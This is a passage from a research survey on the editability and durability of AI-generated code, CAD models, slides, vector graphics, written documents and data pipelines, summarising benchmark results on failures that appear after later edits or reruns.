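Churn looks less alarming in studies with comparison groups. In the *Will It Survive?* data, within 14 days of the merge, people changed 8.3% of lines from supervised agents, 9.6% of lines written by humans and 12.0% of lines from Devin. Duplication did not clearly rise in the Cursor study, and AI-generated code had less of it in Mao and colleagues' data, although LeadDev also warns that AI tools often repeat code.

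### Projects, developers, models and AI maintainers

The type of project affects all these comparisons. Only about a quarter of the repositories in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* contained code from both supervised agents and Devin, so the two groups come largely from different projects. Across all the repositories, Devin's hazard ratio was 0.90, but in the 31 that also contained human code it was 0.62. Comparing code within a project helps, but developers may still give agents the simple jobs and keep the difficult ones for themselves.

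Developers' skill is harder to adjust for, because a commit records a developer's name but not their experience. In the *Echoes of AI* trial, the first developer's Java skill was linked to a larger difference in code structure than AI use was. If an experienced developer and a beginner use the same agent, the history would label the code from both as AI-written, even though the experienced developer may check the agent's work closely and leave code that lasts longer.

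The models also change faster than researchers can observe the results. The agents' pull requests in AIDev date from July 2025 or earlier, and the Cursor projects had adopted the tool by March 2025. Timing seems to matter even within AIDev, where Devin's hazard ratio within the same projects was 0.95 overall but 0.61 for pull requests merged from 16 May 2025 onwards. A better version of Devin or a different set of projects or tasks could explain the lower ratio.

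Agents increasingly maintain agent-written code as well. They made nearly half of the later changes to agent-written lines in Xia and Miller's projects, which all used agents regularly, compared with less than a tenth in the older AIDev data. When agents open a pull request to fix earlier agent work, they write an average of 87.4% of its commits, according to *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026).

Coding agents weaken the link between the number of edits to code and the effort people put into it. An agent can rewrite a file five times overnight without taking up much of anyone's time. That leaves five edits in the history, compared with one from a developer who spends two days working out how a function behaves before changing a single line.

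## Changing AI-generated designs: CAD models, slides and graphics

People also change AI-generated designs after delivery. A drawing of a machine part, a slide or a logo can match the requested picture exactly and still be hard to edit, because editing depends on the objects, groups and dimensions stored in the file. A bitmap stores only pixels, so it gives less support for changing a single object than a vector file does, as Wang, Hao and colleagues note in *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026).

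A bar chart on a slide may be a real chart with a data table behind it, or a few rectangles that look like one. If a sales figure changes, someone can update the real chart by typing in the new number, but with rectangles they have to work out the bar's new height and resize it by hand. In a vector graphic, a flower may be a separate group of shapes, or it may share one outline with its stem, so recolouring the flower recolours the stem too.

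Engineers mostly use parametric CAD (computer-aided design), in which the file stores a sequence of operations with dimensions, such as drawing a rectangle, giving it thickness and cutting a hole. The software rebuilds the part whenever someone changes a dimension. Later operations often depend on earlier ones. Camba, Contero and Company (2016), in *Parametric CAD Modeling*, explain that a change carries through the whole part when these dependencies are well chosen, but that even a small change can break the part if they are not.

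Different sequences of operations can produce the same shape. In *MIRAGE-CAD*, Zhan (2026) gives the example of a cylinder, which a designer can make by extruding a circle, revolving a rectangle or cutting a round pocket through a block. The finished shape does not record design intent, which is what engineers call the relationships that should hold when a part changes.

### A plate with four holes

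A plate is 100 mm wide and 60 mm high, with a hole near each corner, 10 mm in from the two nearest edges. One CAD file places the holes by absolute coordinates measured from the bottom left corner, so the right-hand holes are at 90 mm. Another places each hole 10 mm from its nearest edges, so the right-hand holes are at the plate's width minus 10 mm. The two plates are identical, so any comparison of their shapes gives them the same score.

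Then someone widens the plate to 140 mm:

| Holes | Intended distance from the left edge | Absolute coordinates | Distance from the edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two on the left | 10 mm | 10 mm | 10 mm |
| Two on the right | 130 mm | 90 mm | 130 mm |

With absolute coordinates, the two right-hand holes end up 40 mm out of place. The software reports no error, because a plate with holes in the wrong places is still a valid solid. If the coordinates were measured from the centre of the plate, the plate would grow on both sides and all four holes would be out of place, each 30 mm from the side edge.

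The better version depends on the plate's purpose. If the plate bolts onto a machine whose holes stay 80 mm apart, the absolute coordinates are right and the edge distances are wrong. A fair test therefore has to specify which features should move and which should stay fixed.

The simplest test is to change a dimension, rebuild the part and count failures, but both plates would pass it. A stricter test also checks whether the holes are where they should be. An evaluator can instead time a person making the change, or give an agent the request and measure the result.

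### Timed changes to human-made models

Researchers were timing changes to CAD models well before AI could generate such models. Johnson and Diwakaran (2011), in *CAD Model Creation and Alteration*, had 30 practising engineers and 107 students build the same part. Half of each group tried to finish quickly, and the other half tried to make the part easy to alter. The models from the top third of each half then went to people from the other half, who had an hour to turn them into a different design.

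| Average time in minutes | Engineers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Building for speed | 16.6 | 37.3 |
| Building for easy alteration | 20.9 | 39.2 |
| Altering a model built for speed | 19.0 | 42.6 |
| Altering a model built for easy alteration | 18.2 | 37.5 |

The engineers spent about four extra minutes making the part easy to alter, which saved less than a minute on the change. At that rate, it would take about six changes to make up the extra time. The students saved five minutes, and more of them finished (36 of 51, compared with 29 of 53). But these savings may be due to chance, because Johnson and Diwakaran tested for differences between engineers and students, not between the two kinds of model. The savings may also reflect differences between the people, since different people altered the two kinds.

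Camba and colleagues measured how long a change took and whether the part was still correct afterwards. They compared three formal modelling methods on three industrial parts and found significant advantages over unstructured modelling. Resilient modelling, which orders operations by their importance and by how likely they are to affect others, gave the best results. A method that removes dependencies between features ran into unexpected problems in many situations. This fits the plate example, where the link between the holes and the width is a useful dependency.

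### Changing a dimension and rebuilding the part

*CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026) applies the stricter kind of rebuild test to AI-generated parts. It gave eight models written briefs and pictures of 300 parts, and one attempt per part to write a program in CadQuery, a Python library for CAD. The evaluator then rebuilt each part with several values of one named dimension. A part passed only if every version was a valid solid, the right feature changed, and protected features stayed the same.

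| Model | Valid solid at the original size | Meets all requirements at the original size | Passes when the dimension changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.0% | 28.3% | 41.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 53.3% | 24.3% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.7% | 30.0% | 39.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.3% | 22.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 13.3% | 5.0% | 6.3% |

Across all eight models, 1,030 of the 2,400 programs produced a valid solid, and 699 of those passed the test with changed dimensions. The evaluator could not score up to 70 of the remaining 331, so between 25% and 32% of the 1,030 failed after the change. A larger share, 58%, already broke a stated requirement at the original size. More programs passed the change test because it did not require a part to meet all those requirements first.

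In one failure, Gemini 3 Flash produced a part that met every requirement at its original size. It had a named dimension for a chamfer (a bevelled edge), but setting that dimension to six different values produced identical parts. In another case, changing the dimension for a flange's radius also moved a cone and a ring of bolt holes. Every version was a valid solid, but at the smallest radius the simulated stress was 3.43 megapascals, compared with 1.15 in the reference design.

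These models are much less capable than current ones, and each part had only one dimension changed. Still, the results show that a working program with named dimensions can be wrong at any size other than the original.

Looser tests produce much higher scores. In *CRAFT*, Rafi, Jignasu and colleagues (2026) tested a system of the same name, in which several cooperating agents write programs for OpenSCAD, a script-based CAD tool. They compared it with single calls to GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o on 468 mechanical parts, raising and lowering each adjustable dimension by 10% and 50%. They counted a change as valid if the program still produced a non-empty shape, a test that the plate with misplaced holes would also pass. The share of valid changes was 99.1% for CRAFT, 97.7% for GPT-5.2 and 95.0% for GPT-4o.

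The number of adjustable dimensions separates the systems better. CRAFT's programs had 13.1 on average, GPT-5.2's had 4.2 and GPT-4o's had 0.1, so most of GPT-4o's parts had nothing to adjust. CRAFT leads partly because it does more work on each part. With extra calls for repairs, visual checks or repeated attempts, GPT-5.2 provided 6.0 or 8.8 adjustable dimensions, depending on the setup. Rafi and colleagues note that a differently worded prompt also helped.

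In addition to the rebuild, Zhan checks whether a change alters the shape at all and what share of the numbers that determine the geometry a user can change through named dimensions. To change any other number, such as the 90 mm in the plate, an engineer has to find it in the program. Zhan recommends evaluating separately whether a program runs, matches the target shape and responds to changed dimensions, after finding that a program can do well on one of these and much worse on another.

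Some CAD benchmarks grade designs without changing them. *CADBench (2026)*, which has 18,000 samples, calls a program editable if it runs and produces a valid solid. Both versions of the plate meet that definition. *Parametric CAD Bench v3 (2026)* has 100 tasks in FreeCAD, an open-source CAD program, and scores shape similarity and compliance with named dimensions. As the chamfer example shows, a named dimension can have the right value without controlling anything.

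### The same shape with different constraints

*HistCAD* comes closest to a large-scale version of the plate experiment. CAD operations usually start from a flat sketch, and constraints on the sketch specify relationships such as two lines staying perpendicular. In *HistCAD*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) made one size change to each of 500 models from academic datasets and 500 from industry. They made each change twice from the same starting shape, once with all the original constraints and once after removing every constraint from the edited sketch except those joining the ends of its lines and curves.

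| Models | Constraints in the edited sketch | Reaches the new size and rebuilds | Also keeps the required relationships and other dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | All | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Academic | Only those joining ends | 100.0% | 53.0% |
| Industrial | All | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| Industrial | Only those joining ends | 82.4% | 36.6% |

About half of the stripped models ended up with the wrong shape, but counting only failed rebuilds would have made them look slightly better than the originals. The originals' scores partly reflect the experiment's design, because Dong and colleagues chose changes that the full constraints could handle within the edited sketch. The comparison still separates the effect of structure from errors already present at delivery better than most of the experiments on code do, since both versions had to start from the same correct shape.

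The researchers then trained a language model, Qwen3-8B, to supply the missing constraints for every sketch in a model. It received the shapes and operations but not the coming change. In its best setup, the results for the two sets of 500 were:

| Outcome | Academic | Industrial |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing shape before the change | 191 | 241 |
| Right shape, but did not reach the new size or rebuild | 21 | 88 |
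| Reached the new size, but broke something else | 26 | 26 |
| Success | 262 | 145 |

Checking the original shape would therefore have caught most of the failures. But of the CAD models that started with the right shape, 15% of the academic ones and 44% of the industrial ones failed after the change. The language model's constraints did not cause all of these failures, because about a fifth of the industrial changes also failed with the original constraints.

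One failure of the last kind involved a circle and an arc that should have kept the same centre. After a change of diameter, their centres were 0.289 mm apart, which exceeded the tolerance of 0.01 mm. The other 21 relationships and dimensions were still correct.

Agents can also make the later change themselves. In a separate part of *CADEngBench*, the eight models edited existing CAD files and succeeded 59% to 72% of the time. They succeeded in 247 of 248 attempts when the edited operation added an independent body, but in only 40% to 46% when the file's operations joined, cut or created several bodies. The parts and the requested changes also differed between these groups, so structure may not be the only reason for the gap. The files were not AI-generated, so the scores measure the models' editing skill rather than the quality of their designs.

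### Slides with real charts and slides with rectangles

For slides, researchers have mostly counted editable objects without trying to edit them. *Slide2PPT* (Chen, Bu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that turns a picture of a slide into a PowerPoint file. Run with five models on 80 scientific figures, the system produced 77 real charts and 126 real tables, compared with 24 and 40 when the same models were asked to write code that draws the slide.

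Part of that difference arose because only 62% of the code attempts produced a file that opened, while all of Slide2PPT's files did. Per usable file, Slide2PPT still produced about twice as many charts and tables. But a real chart may contain the wrong numbers, and a system that mistakes other objects for tables would get a higher count. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and write that tests with actual edits are still needed.

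A slide's appearance did not reliably show whether its file contained these objects. A commercial converter, WPS AIPPT, matched the original pictures more closely than Slide2PPT on two of the visual similarity measures, but none of the files it produced contained a real chart.

Other benchmarks do run edits, but on slides that people made. *PPTArena (2025)* has editing requests for 100 existing presentations, which contain 2,125 slides. *EditPPT (2026)* specifies which shapes an edit should change and which it must leave alone. Both grade the agent that makes the edit. Their requests could test AI-made presentations if the same agent carried them out on AI-made and human-made versions of the same slides.

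*InfoVis (2026)* treats each slide as an image, both when creating it and when editing it. Its 1,527 test cases measure content, how well the slide follows instructions, appearance, and use of the supplied images. The scores don't show whether someone could open the slide and correct a number.

### Edits to vector graphics

Vector graphics have the largest test with actual edits. Zhu, Deganutti and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Evaluation Metrics for SVG Generation via Leave-One-Out Analysis*, made more than 19,000 automatic edits to files in SVG, a common vector format. They recoloured, deleted, moved, resized or reordered the shapes belonging to one object in the picture, then measured how much of the visible change affected that object:

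edit precision = change to the target ÷ (change to the target + change to other objects)

If recolouring a flower changes 80 units of the picture in the flower and 20 in the stem, the precision is 80 ÷ 100 = 0.8.

On the most complex graphics, files written by four language models scored between 0.74 and 0.80, with Claude Opus 4.5 highest. The original human-made files scored 0.56. However, 98% of those originals were automatic exports in which the software had merged the outlines of separate objects to save space. A designer's working file might score much higher, so the result does not show that models build graphics better than people do.

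VTracer, a program that traces a picture into shapes by fixed rules, also scored 0.80, and used an average of 53 shapes per graphic to Claude's 27. The test selected the right shapes automatically, so it did not measure the time a person would spend finding them. It also used the same maps of where each object lies to choose the shapes and to score the damage, a weakness that Zhu and colleagues acknowledge.

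The researchers also tested whether purity, a structural score that measures how far each shape belongs to a single object, could predict the results without making any edits. Edits were more precise in files with higher purity, but the correlation across different levels of complexity was only about 0.1. Purity is therefore more useful for comparing systems than for judging a single file.

Deleting an object can also reveal that the object behind it is incomplete. If a cup covers part of a table and the file stores only the visible part of the table, deleting the cup leaves a hole. *Compositional SVG Generation via VLM-Driven Hierarchical Semantic Parsing (2026)* proposes a test that deletes one object at a time and measures the errors left in the picture.

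Human ratings of editability also exist. For *Hierarchical SVG Tokenization (2026)*, eight professionals opened generated files in Adobe Illustrator and scored their layering and ease of editing from 1 to 5. The researchers' own system, HiVG-3B, came first on every scale. The review did not time any changes, so the scores are predictions of how easy editing would be, like a maintainer's opinion of a patch.

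In an example from *LayerCanvas (2026)*, moving one element of a layered infographic left its surroundings largely intact, while moving it in a version generated as a single image also redrew unrelated content.

None of these tests involves changing an interface design, such as the layout of an app or web page. Chen and colleagues cite Design2Code, a benchmark for turning screenshots into code, but it tests the page as delivered. A high score would not show whether a designer could later add a menu item without moving everything below it by hand.

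## Revising and relying on AI-written documents

A document has no tests that fail when someone changes it. If an editor forgets to update a figure, people notice only when they revise the document again, act on the figure or copy it into another document. Revision is the easiest of these uses to test, because an evaluator can decide beforehand what an edit should and shouldn't change.

### A memo and the documents behind it

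Business documents often come in sets. A memo may depend on notes about the evidence, a list of criteria and a plan, so a change to one can make the others wrong. In *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, Rosen and Rosen (2026) had GPT-5.2 update a set that advised a health system on whether to offer more remote appointments.

The experiment compared three ways of running the model. A basic version received the old memo, the current source material and an ordinary request for an update. An informed version also received a note of what had changed. The third version used execution lineage, which tracks which documents feed into which and rewrites only those affected by the change.

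One update added a requirement to the criteria that the first year of expansion be budget-neutral. This required changes to the plan and memo but not to the evidence. The other update added material about recruiting staff, which had no bearing on the memo, so the right response was to leave the memo unchanged. Each version attempted each update three times.

| Version | Memo reflects the new constraint | Memo agrees with the supporting documents (0 to 1) | Memo left alone after the recruiting update | Recruiting material added to the memo |
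|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Always | 0.50 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Informed | Always | 0.50 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Execution lineage | Always | 1.00 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The memo had the correct budget update in all three versions, so a grader who checked only the memo would have passed them all. But in the basic and informed versions, the memo no longer fully agreed with the documents behind it. Anyone who later works from an outdated plan will inherit the error.

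However, the 0.50 may be due more to the assignment than to the model. The basic and informed versions each made one model call and wrote 2,000 to 2,400 tokens, while execution lineage made two calls and wrote about 4,300. Only execution lineage seems to have been asked to rewrite the plan as well.

The recruiting update is a fairer test, since the model only had to leave the memo unchanged. Telling it what had changed did not help. But execution lineage had a map showing that the memo did not depend on recruiting, which nearly supplies the answer. In a real project, somebody has to get that map right, and Rosen and Rosen acknowledge that mistakes in it would reduce the advantage. Both work for ThruWire, and the winning system is their own. They also made only one update to each set, so the idea that inconsistencies build up over many revisions is an inference.

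Their companion paper, *Intermediate Artifacts as First-Class Citizens* (2026), proposes criteria for grading a whole set of documents but runs no tests. One is traceability, meaning that a reader can follow each conclusion in the memo back to the document that introduced it. Others require that an update leave unaffected documents alone, that outdated versions no longer pass for current ones, and that people can correct a mistake where it arose instead of patching the memo.

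Two of the proposed scores compare the documents a system changed with those it should have changed:

precision = documents changed correctly ÷ all documents changed

recall = documents changed correctly ÷ all documents that needed changing

In the paper's example, a budget constraint should change the criteria, plan, recommendation and memo, but not the table of claims. Suppose a system changes the criteria, the memo and the table of claims. The memo might still read well, but only two of the three changes were needed, so precision is 67%. The system made two of the four necessary changes, so recall is 50%.

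### Twenty edits that should cancel out

Damage from repeated editing is hard to measure because somebody normally has to work out what the document should look like after each edit. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) avoids this by using pairs of edits in which the second undoes the first. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, and then, in a new session, merges them back into one file in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original.

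The benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, recipes and music notation. Each of 19 models made ten such round trips per set, or 20 edits. A separate program for each field compares the content of the result with the original. A recipe's score falls if 200 g of butter becomes 800 g, but not if it becomes 0.2 kg.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 |
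|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

The three best models lost 25% of the content on average, and the average across all 19 models was about half. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits but were 16 points apart after 20, so a short test would have missed a large difference between them. The exception was Python code, which 17 of the 19 models preserved almost perfectly. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98% in only 11 of the 52 fields.

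Most documents lost points in occasional large drops rather than a little each time, although the averages decline slowly. Round trips that lowered the score by at least 10 points caused about 80% of the total loss, and many others did almost no harm. Gemini made an error that large on the first round trip in 6.5% of its runs, and at some point in 38.1%, so a user who finds the first edit sound could easily stop checking too soon. Weaker models mostly deleted content, which a reader may notice, while the best models mostly kept the content but introduced errors into it.

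The average loss slowed over time, although Laban and colleagues describe the errors as compounding. GPT 5.4 lost 20.6 points over the first ten edits and 7.9 over the next ten. If every round trip had preserved 94.3% of what it started with, as the first did, the final score would have been about 56% instead of 71.5%. The slowdown does not show that damaged documents are as easy to edit as sound ones, because the most fragile documents may have suffered most of their damage early, and the later round trips often repeated earlier tasks. To test whether damage makes editing harder, researchers would have to run the same edit on damaged and intact copies of a document, as BOBA-Bench does with code.

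The losses kept growing over longer runs, and GPT 5.4 fell below 60% after 100 edits. GPT 5.4 also did worse on longer documents. After 20 edits, it scored 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on those of about 10,000. Giving four GPT models basic tools for editing files and running code lowered their scores by about 6 points on average.

In May 2026, Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* described the benchmark as a stress test, not a measure of whether users get their work done. Commercial products can reduce the damage by checking each edit. The score measures only whether content survived a round trip of edits, not how well the model carried out the request. The tested models are no longer the newest, and the best GPT score rose from 14.7% to 71.5% in 16 months, so current models probably lose less.

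### Reports that lose old content as they gain new

Real revisions usually add something, so they cannot be undone and compared with the original. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested such revisions with five deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. Experts had listed the points a good report should cover for each research question. After the first draft, a simulated user asked the agent to add a missing point, change the format, or just reflect on the report and revise it.

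The agents did what the user asked about 90% of the time or more in nearly every case. But when they added a missing point, an average of 31% of the points they had already covered got worse or disappeared. The average was 21% for format changes, which should not affect the content. Four of the five agents covered less of the expert lists after the user told them exactly what was missing.

A language model scored each point 0, 0.5 or 1. It may score the same passage differently on a second try, so some of the apparent loss could be noise. Noise is less likely to explain the loss of citations. When asked to reflect on its report, Perplexity's agent returned a version with no citations 68% of the time.

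Agents also undid their own earlier fixes. Perplexity's agent had satisfied 90% of the user's requests after the first revision, but only 66% of all requests to date were still satisfied after the third, even though the agent still had access to the earlier feedback.

Asking for several additions at once did less damage per revision than asking for one. Handing the revision to a separate model that was better at following instructions cut the share of damaged points from 29.6% to 10.7% for OpenAI's agent, and from 25.6% to 9.5% for DR Tulu, an open-source one. This suggests that much of the damage came from how the agents revised, not from the reports themselves. However, for both agents, citations supported the text less often after the separate model's revision than after an ordinary one. The agents ran on models that are now old, such as o4-mini and GPT-4.1-mini.

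These experiments measure real consequences of an edit, but the results mostly reflect how well the editor did. The documents in DELEGATE-52 came from the web, and each research agent revised its own report. To find out whether AI-written reports are harder to revise than human-written ones, researchers would need a paired experiment like those on code, with equally accurate reports of both kinds.

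### Text passed from model to model

People also build new documents from old ones, for instance by summarising a report for a presentation and then turning the presentation into a press release. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) imitated this with chains of translations, in which each model worked from the previous one's output. Small changes in wording, meaning and fact accumulated. The paper also used chains with more languages and models to explore how variety speeds this up. Stricter instructions and less randomness in the models' word choice reduced the distortion but did not eliminate it.

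*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) found that when models repeatedly paraphrase or translate a sentence, it can fall into a cycle of the same few versions instead of drifting further. A text that looks stable may therefore still contain an error from an early step.

Even one AI rewrite can change a text's meaning considerably. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) used a numerical representation of meaning to compare people's revisions of their essays with GPT-5-mini's revisions of the same essays. The model shifted the meaning further than people did, and mostly in the same direction, even when it was told to make minimal edits. People's revisions varied more in direction. But a shift in meaning is not necessarily a fault, since a good revision may change an argument on purpose.

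People's opinions of the edited document are more informative. In *Writing as a testbed for open ended agents* (2025), people rated documents after each of ten rounds of AI edits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the most correct edits but added so much text that the meaning drifted and the ratings fell. GPT-4o's edits were less often correct but more cautious, and its improvements lasted better. A series of edits can therefore make a document worse even if each edit is correct.

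These four studies measure changes in the text or people's opinions of it. None had anyone use the finished text for a task, so any harm to a later reader is an inference.

### Testing a document on its readers

A more direct test is to give readers the document and check whether they can do what it is for. Suppose two handover notes for a hospital ward both get 4.5 out of 5 for clarity. Twenty nurses read each note and say when the patient should restart a medicine. With one note 18 of them get it right, and with the other only 11 do, a difference that matters to the patient but that the ratings didn't show.

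Rereading the weaker note would show what went wrong. A wrong date is an error that was there from the start, and a careful check against the patient's record would have caught it. If the date is right but appears in the middle of a paragraph about diet, every statement in the note may be true, and the problem is its structure. This kind of test can therefore separate errors from poor structure in documents quite easily, provided somebody checks the facts first. It also needs a comparison group who answer without the note, because experienced nurses may guess correctly.

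The best-known figures on how AI-written documents affect their recipients come from a survey, not a test of this kind. In 2025, BetterUp, a company that sells coaching, and Stanford's Social Media Lab asked 1,150 full-time US employees about "workslop", polished AI-generated work that lacks substance and leaves the recipient to fix it. Forty per cent said they had received some in the past month, and estimated that each case took nearly two hours to deal with.

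The survey covers a later consequence, but everything in it is self-reported. Recipients had to guess whether a colleague had used AI, and people are more likely to suspect AI when the work is bad. Recipients also estimated the time from memory. Without a similar figure for poor work that people wrote themselves, we can't tell how much of the two hours is due to AI.

A polished document may mislead its recipients more than it used to. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour (2026), in *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling*, argue that people often treat a text as evidence of the work behind it. A tailored email, for example, suggests that the sender spent time learning about the recipient. When AI can write the same email in seconds, the email is weaker evidence of that effort, even if the sender wrote it without AI.

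Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour also point out that writing can make the author think, which is one reason to require judges to explain their decisions. If AI writes the explanation, the loss of that thinking may take much longer to appear. A manager who has AI write a plan may get a good document but be unable, six months later, to say why the alternatives were rejected. They present no data on how often this happens, but the problem resembles the experiment in which developers who had used AI struggled to explain why their code worked as it did.

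### Contradictions in long stories

In a long text, early passages restrict what later ones can say. If a story puts a village two days' ride from the capital, a character cannot later walk there from the capital in a morning. A model can therefore create a problem in chapter one that appears only in chapter six, and an evaluator can find it without waiting for anyone to revise the text.

In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked a range of models to write 2,000 stories each, with a target of 8,000 to 10,000 words per story. An automated checker looked for contradictions and quoted the conflicting passages as evidence. In one example, a patient's name is Michael Johnson in a hospital file but Robert Wilson on the patient's identification card.

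The study counts contradictions per 10,000 words because longer stories have more room for mistakes. GPT-5 had the fewest, at 0.11, compared with 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.45 for MiniMax M1. GPT-5's stories averaged about 9,000 words, so the checker found roughly one contradiction in every 11 stories. The most common mistakes were about facts and the order of events.

The true numbers are probably higher, because the checker found only 55.0% of the 1,000 contradictions that the researchers planted in 200 stories to test it. Two professional novelists found only 17.1%. They earned a dollar per story and finished within two days, so they can't have read very closely. But few people read a long report more closely, so a reader's approval is weak evidence that a long text is consistent.

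Many contradictions appeared far from the passage they conflicted with. In stories with conflicting dates or times, the original fact appeared 23% of the way through on average, and the contradiction appeared at 49%. Contradictions about geography had the widest gap, at 31% of the story's length. For slips in the narrator's point of view, the gap was within about 5%, so they look more like lapses of attention than failures to remember an early chapter.

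The number of contradictions rose roughly in proportion to story length, which suggests a fairly steady rate of error. The rate should rise if each new fact makes the next chapter harder to write, but the checker may have missed such an increase. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) reports that when a model judges a whole story of 50,000 or 100,000 words, the number of contradictions it lists grows far more slowly than the story, because it cannot list them all.

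The paper's solution is to place a marker late in the story. The judge still uses everything before the marker as evidence, but reports a contradiction only if the later of the two conflicting passages comes after the marker. The section to check is then the same size in every story, however long the rest is. This makes it fairer to compare a short story with a long one, or the same model's work at 50,000 and 100,000 words.

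This method finds inherited failures but not poor structure, because a contradiction is an error in the finished text. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it also cannot tell a mistake from a deliberate twist. Whether a contradiction matters depends on the reader and the text. A novel's reader may never notice that a character's eyes have changed colour, but an engineer who takes a pressure limit from page 12 of a manual may not know that page 90 gives a different one.

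## Rerunning and changing AI-built data pipelines and spreadsheets

A typical data pipeline extracts records from sources such as a shop's tills, cleans and combines them, and loads the results into tables that people use for reports. A scheduler runs these steps every hour or every night, and each run receives different data.

One correct table is weak evidence that the next run will be correct. A supplier may rename a column, or send amounts in cents instead of euros. Some records arrive days late, and others arrive twice. A job that crashes has to run again. The business may also change a definition, for example by deciding that customers who have bought nothing for 90 days no longer count as active.

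### A daily job that runs twice

A job loads Monday's 1,000 sales, worth 50,000 in total, by adding them to the end of a table. The table has the right rows and the right total, so the job passes its check. One night the job finishes loading but crashes before reporting success, and the scheduler runs it again. The table now has 2,000 rows for that day and a total of 100,000, with no error message. Another version of the job first deletes any rows already in the table for that day. After the same crash and rerun, the table still has 1,000 rows.

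The second version is idempotent, which means running it again on the same input gives the same result as running it once. If R(s) is the table's state after a run that starts from state s, then R(R(s)) = R(s).

Idempotence doesn't protect against everything. Suppose 20 of Monday's sales arrive on Wednesday, in a delivery of their own. The version that replaces the day's rows would delete the first 1,000 sales and keep only the 20 late ones, unless it can fetch the whole day's data again. A third version gives each sale an ID and adds only sales whose ID is not yet in the table. Each row below starts from one normal run:

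| What happens next | Correct rows for Monday | Job that appends | Job that replaces the day | Job that checks IDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The same run repeats after a crash | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 20 late sales arrive alone | 1,020 | 1,020 | 20 | 1,020 |

Engineers knew about such faults long before AI agents wrote pipelines. In 2015, Sculley and colleagues at Google argued in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that dependencies on data can create more maintenance work than dependencies on code, because few tools track them. In one of their examples, a model adapts to the error in a badly calibrated input, so it gets worse when another team corrects that input.

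Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed 53 AI practitioners for a 2021 study of what they called data cascades, in which a fault in the data causes problems much later and far from its source. About 92% of the practitioners had experienced at least one. The study concerns data used in machine-learning models, but faulty data can affect a sales report in the same way.

### Pipelines that are right once

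*ArrivalBench* (Kothari, 2026) is the most direct test of AI-built pipelines. Eleven models wrote pipelines for 40 tasks, with five attempts at each. The instructions specified that the script would run once per delivery and that its tables would persist between runs, but did not mention late or repeated records. A test program ran each script on one fixed dataset and gave the model up to three tries to get it right.

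The program then ran the finished pipeline on the same records in different delivery patterns. Some records came late, out of order or twice, and sometimes a crash forced a rerun. A few tasks also added a column. The final table should match one calculated from the complete data in a single step, however the records arrive.

On the fixed data, Codestral passed 86.0% of the time, and each of the other ten models passed at least 97.9% of the time. The models differed widely under the other delivery patterns. Of the pipelines that had passed and did not crash later, 7.0% of GPT-5.6 Sol's gave a wrong table without raising an error, compared with 35.2% of Kimi K3's and 79.2% of Codestral's. When Kothari repeated the experiment with newly written pipelines, no model's rate changed by more than 5.9 percentage points.

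Some weaker models' pipelines failed even when several deliveries arrived complete and in order, which is a more basic mistake. Excluding those pipelines and Codestral, the rates range from 7.0% to 57.6%.

These are mostly untested errors rather than code debt, because they appear without anyone changing the code. Finding them also takes little compute. Rerunning all 200 of a model's pipelines under every pattern took 230 seconds on one processor core.

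The added columns caused crashes but no silent errors, because a script stops with an error when it refers to a column that does not exist yet. However, only two tasks included this change, and a switch from euros to cents would not stop the script.

### Telling the model what could go wrong

It is debatable whether a pipeline should handle problems that the request never mentioned. Kothari considers this basic competence, since the systems that deliver data warn that they may send a record twice. But four practising engineers given the same request for five of the tasks did no better. Of their seven pipelines that passed the fixed test and never crashed, four silently produced wrong results. The engineers were unpaid and had no help from the test program, so the comparison is very rough.

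Kothari also tried adding a paragraph warning that data might arrive late, twice or out of order, or that a run might repeat:

| Model | Silently wrong, without and with the warning | Crashed or gave no result | Any failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 7.0% → 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16.7% → 0.0% | 5.0% → 1.5% | 21.0% → 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.2% → 10.5% | 9.0% → 37.0% | 51.0% → 44.0% |
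| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.2% → 35.1% | 30.5% → 29.5% | 67.5% → 54.5% |

The two strongest models evidently knew how to write a safe pipeline but did not always do so without being asked. After the warning, Sonnet 5 usually set the database to reject duplicate rows, so a repeated record stopped the whole script instead of being counted twice. That is still an improvement for the user, because a crash is visible at once, while a doubled total may end up in a quarterly report.

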